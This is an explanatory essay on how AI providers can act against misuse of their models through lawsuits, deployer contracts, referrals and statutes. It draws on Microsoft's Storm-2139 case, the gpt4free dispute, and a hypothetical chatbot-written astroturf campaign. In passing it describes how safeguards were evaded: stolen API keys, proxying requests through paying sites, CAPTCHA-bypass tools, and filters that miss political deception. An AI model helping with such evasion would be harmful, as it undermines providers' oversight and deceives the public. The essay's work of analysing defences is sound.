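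Microsoft sued ten John Does in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024. It said it chose that court partly because the group used web addresses ending in .org and .net, and the organisations that manage those endings are both based in Reston, Virginia. The group had also stored images on a server in the state.

The judge let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation while the case was still sealed, so the group had no warning. The cybersecurity news site teiss identifies the website as aitism.net.

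When the court unsealed the papers in January 2025, members began blaming one another. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), an anonymous forum user linked the alias "Fiz" to a LinkedIn profile, and suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to accuse others. Some people also published the lawyers' personal details and photographs.

On 27 February Microsoft named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft said it had identified them through its own investigation and evidence gathered in the lawsuit, but it didn't say how it had confirmed each name. It had also identified two people in the United States but kept their names private because they might face criminal charges, and it dropped its claims against one of them for the time being.

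The amended complaint makes seven claims: one for computer misuse, two under anti-circumvention law, and one each for trademark violation, racketeering, trespass to chattels and interference with Microsoft's customer contracts. None is for breach of contract, although Microsoft says the images broke its terms. This is probably because the group used other people's accounts, so the only clear contracts were with the victims.

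The anti-circumvention claims would largely remove the need to prove a loss, because the law sets damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act. Microsoft alleges at least 2,500 acts, which would come to between $500,000 and $6.25 million. Racketeering law allows triple damages and legal fees, but Microsoft has to prove an organised pattern of listed crimes. It alleges wire fraud (a scheme to get money or property by deception over a network) and fraud involving stolen access codes.

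The trademark claim is stranger because it relies on accurate labels that Microsoft attached itself. Microsoft's service adds a hidden label to each image it makes, naming Microsoft as the source. Microsoft argues that the labels on these images would make people think it was connected with the images.

No final judgment appears to be public. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of its cases that runs to June 2026, credits the suit with seizing domains and cutting off the group's income, but mentions no damages or arrests. The misuse of the stolen keys had ended by September 2024, when Microsoft cancelled and replaced them. The lawsuit came three months later and was useful mainly for taking down the group's website and exposing its members.

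### Why stolen keys made the case easier

Microsoft says in its complaint that its computers "are not generally open for access by any user of the internet". A provider can't say that about a page that needs no login. The last column below is a judgement about how each claim would fare for such a page.

| Claim | What Microsoft could point to | What a provider could point to on a no-login page |
|---|---|---|
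| Computer misuse | Stolen keys used to enter a service reserved for customers | Usually nothing, since anyone may enter |
| Anti-circumvention | Keys that worked as a lock on Microsoft's copyrighted software | At most a CAPTCHA or a similar barrier |
| Trademark | Microsoft's name in a hidden label on each image | Nothing, if the posts don't use the provider's name |
| Racketeering | Organised fraud at paying customers' expense | Little, since the service is free |
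| Trespass to chattels | A burden on its computers and the cost of investigating | Only traffic heavy enough to harm the service |
| Interference with contracts | Customers whose balances the group had run down | Nothing, if no customer's account is involved |

A campaign operator who makes fake accounts falls somewhere in between. In May 2026 Microsoft sued four unknown people over an operation that disguised malicious software as legitimate programs. Two of them had allegedly opened more than 580 fraudulent Microsoft accounts. This time Microsoft included a claim for breach of contract, according to Internet Cases' *Computer Crime*. Someone who opens an account under a false name still accepts the terms, unlike someone who uses a stolen key.

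Non-contract claims may be most useful against businesses that supply campaign operators. In 2023, Microsoft took legal action against a group in Vietnam that had created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts and sold them along with tools for getting past CAPTCHAs. Microsoft says seizing the group's infrastructure cut fraudulent sign-ups by about 60%. A provider that needs fake accounts to be expensive could achieve more with one such case than by suing buyers one at a time. This approach wouldn't work against the tram opponent, who didn't buy anything.

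### When misuse comes through a deployer

Suppose the tram opponent writes the fifty comments with a chatbot on a shop's website. The provider can't identify the opponent, but it knows the shop, which has signed a contract and pays a monthly bill. The shop also controls how the page works.

According to Microsoft's complaint, its terms for Azure OpenAI make the customer responsible for any use by its visitors that breaks the agreement. The customer must also test its application, look for fraudulent behaviour, and put strong limits on what people can type and what the model can answer. The terms also forbid fake accounts and deceptive content about elections or civic life.

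The limits on input and output may be the most useful of these requirements. A shop's chatbot needs to answer questions about deliveries and returns. If it declines everything else, it blocks the tram comments without anyone having to assess the user's politics or identify them. A general chatbot such as Duck.ai can't be limited this way, because people use it to write all kinds of things.

Microsoft's own filters wouldn't stop the campaign, because for text they mainly detect hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and a retired nurse's complaint about a tram contains none of those. The campaign could therefore get through even if a contract required every standard safeguard.

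Records help more. According to the complaint, Microsoft keeps prompts and replies for up to 30 days, so it could still search them if the local newspaper became suspicious after two weeks. But some customers can get permission to turn the storage off, and Microsoft stores records by customer, so the shop's visitors would be mixed together. A provider could require deployers to attach a random session number to each request, which would show that fifty comments came from one session without revealing who wrote them.

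A contract can also let the provider audit the deployer's records and safeguards. Audits are practical for a few large partners but not for thousands of small shops, and they can't recover records that a deployer never kept.

The strongest tool is suspending the deployer's access. When Microsoft confirms abuse, it emails the customer, usually gives it a chance to explain or fix the problem, and may cut off access if the abuse continues. A business that depends on the model has a strong reason to respond. But suspension would cut off all of the deployer's visitors for what one of them did, and a provider may hesitate to lose a partner that brings in a lot of money. The campaign operator can also move to another deployer's page in a minute.

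A provider could sue the deployer without identifying the visitor or proving that the visitor accepted any terms. It would need to show only that the misuse came through the deployer's account and that the contract makes the deployer responsible. It would still have to prove its loss, and business contracts often cap damages. Suing a deployer over a stranger's misuse would also frighten other customers, so a provider will probably threaten to suspend the account instead.

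### OpenAI and gpt4free

Sometimes a front end has no agreement with the provider. In 2023 a European computer science student known as Xtekky ran gpt4free, a project on the code-sharing site GitHub that gave people free access to GPT-4. It passed their questions through websites that paid OpenAI for the model, including You.com and Quora. The project gained 14,000 stars, GitHub's version of likes, in a week, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI Threatens Popular GitHub Project With Lawsuit Over API Use*.

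Xtekky said OpenAI had sent a letter demanding that he take the project down within five days or face a lawsuit. PC Gamer's *OpenAI threatens legal action against the developer of a free GPT4-powered chatbot* reports that he replied that his scripts never connected to OpenAI directly and that OpenAI should contact the websites instead. He also pointed out that the sites could block outside requests but hadn't.

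Xtekky had a reasonable point that the websites could solve the problem. They had contracts with OpenAI, were paying for the extra use and could change their own systems. OpenAI could have required them to make those changes. It had a weaker position against Xtekky, unless he had accepted its terms in some other way. The websites might have had their own claims against him, since their terms may well have forbidden this use.

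Xtekky hadn't complied when Digital Trends covered the dispute, and he said OpenAI should file a complaint through GitHub's copyright process. That might not have helped OpenAI, because the scripts apparently didn't copy its code. OpenAI doesn't seem to have carried out its threat, since Henderson and Lemley knew of no suit by a model's maker to enforce its terms as of their writing in 2025.

Removing the project would also have had a limited effect, because anyone can copy public code and repost it. If the websites had blocked the requests, every copy that relied on those sites would have stopped working.

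### Referring a campaign to someone else

A provider can refer the tram comments to the newspaper, which has the power to delete them. The simplest referral is a list of comments that match one chat session, so that the newspaper's moderators can compare the accounts that posted them. Social networks can do the same on a larger scale, and companies already exchange such tips. The newspaper needs only the matching text, so the provider can keep most of what the user typed private.

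The police can act only if someone has committed a crime. Threats, fraud and some election offences qualify, but posting an opinion under a false name usually doesn't. When Microsoft named the four people in the Storm-2139 case, it said it was preparing to refer people to law enforcement in the United States and abroad. No arrests have been reported in the case.

Microsoft has had better results against phishing, or tricking people into giving up their passwords. In November 2024 it worked with part of the Linux Foundation to seize 240 domains from a group that sold ready-made phishing kits. In February 2026 an Egyptian court sentenced members of the group to two to three years in prison and fined them about $30,000. The case shows that a company's civil action and a criminal prosecution can reinforce each other, even across borders. But phishing is a crime with obvious victims almost everywhere,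 and a government is unlikely to prosecute a campaign it has paid for.

Governments can use other powers against foreign influence operations. In September 2024 the US Justice Department seized 32 domains used by Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that imitated well-known news sites. The department relied on money-laundering and trademark law, so it didn't have to show that the articles were false. A news organisation could bring its own trademark claim if a campaign copied its name, and that claim would be much stronger than an AI provider's.

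The US government can sanction people abroad whom it cannot arrest. On 31 December 2024 the US Treasury sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise in Moscow, which it said had used generative AI, with support from Russian military intelligence, to fill fake news sites. Sanctions freeze a target's American assets and generally bar Americans from doing business with it. Providers can give the Treasury evidence, although there is no public sign that an AI company's tip led to this decision.

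The sanctions seem to have had little effect. Recorded Future links the centre to CopyCop, which kept growing in 2025 and was very likely running its own models, so it didn't need an American provider. Sanctions are also hard to enforce on a no-login page, where the provider has no name to check against a sanctions list.

### Should the law define forbidden uses?

Henderson and Lemley prefer statutes to private terms for several reasons. Companies write their terms alone and can change them, while a law goes through a political process. Terms can also deter honest safety researchers, who worry about breaking them, without deterring people who mean harm. And companies choose which terms to enforce, so Henderson and Lemley expect them to pursue competitors well before they pursue anyone for deceiving the public.

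They acknowledge that laws on AI can be unreasonable too. But many of the worst uses, such as child sexual abuse material and defamation, are already illegal in many places, and legislatures could ban others, such as sexual images made without consent.

Henderson and Lemley's proposal works less well for disinformation, because the First Amendment limits what American governments can forbid people to say. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that a lie doesn't lose its protection just because it is false. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive election deepfakes because it restricted too much protected speech. The First Amendment doesn't bind companies, so a provider can forbid the same content in its terms. Henderson and Lemley recognise this as an advantage of private rules, but they worry about a few large companies controlling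 what people can find out.

A law that targets deception about who is speaking has a better chance than one that targets false claims. Since 2019, California has forbidden using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote, unless the bot's owner discloses that it is a bot. But the law defines a bot as an account whose posts are mostly automated, and it covers only websites with at least 10 million American visitors a month. It therefore doesn't cover the tram opponent, who posts by hand on a local newspaper's site.

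A legislature could instead forbid one person from posing as many members of the public in a local vote. Such a law would closely fit the tram campaign and would apply whether or not anyone had used AI. It would have to leave room for satire, fiction and ordinary pseudonyms, and the authorities would still have to find the person responsible.

### What the law already requires of providers

The EU's AI Act requires companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, which are risks large enough to affect society as a whole. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025, separate from the one on marking AI-generated content, explains how to comply. Every signatory must assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, which covers using persuasion or deception to distort what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do.

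Signatories have to study this risk before releasing a model, put safeguards in place and monitor for problems afterwards. The safeguards can include filtering requests and limiting access to approved users, but the code doesn't require a login for everyone. A provider could reasonably decide that a free chatbot with good refusals and monitoring is acceptable. The duty also concerns what the model makes possible on a large scale, so one campaign about a town's tram wouldn't show that a provider had broken it.

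American state laws require less on this subject. California's 2025 law on frontier models requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. It defines these by deaths, serious injuries or at least a billion dollars of damage from causes that include weapons and cyberattacks but not political deception. Many states restrict election deepfakes or require labels on them, but these laws mostly apply to the people who make or distribute the material.

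The California AI Transparency Act requires large providers to mark AI-generated content and to make businesses that license their models keep the marking in place. Henderson and Lemley doubt that these licence terms will achieve much with open-weight models, because courts may not enforce them and users have little incentive to comply. The provider of a hosted model is better placed to enforce them, since it can cut off a deployer that removes the marks. But the act covers only images, video and audio, so it doesn't require marks on written comments.
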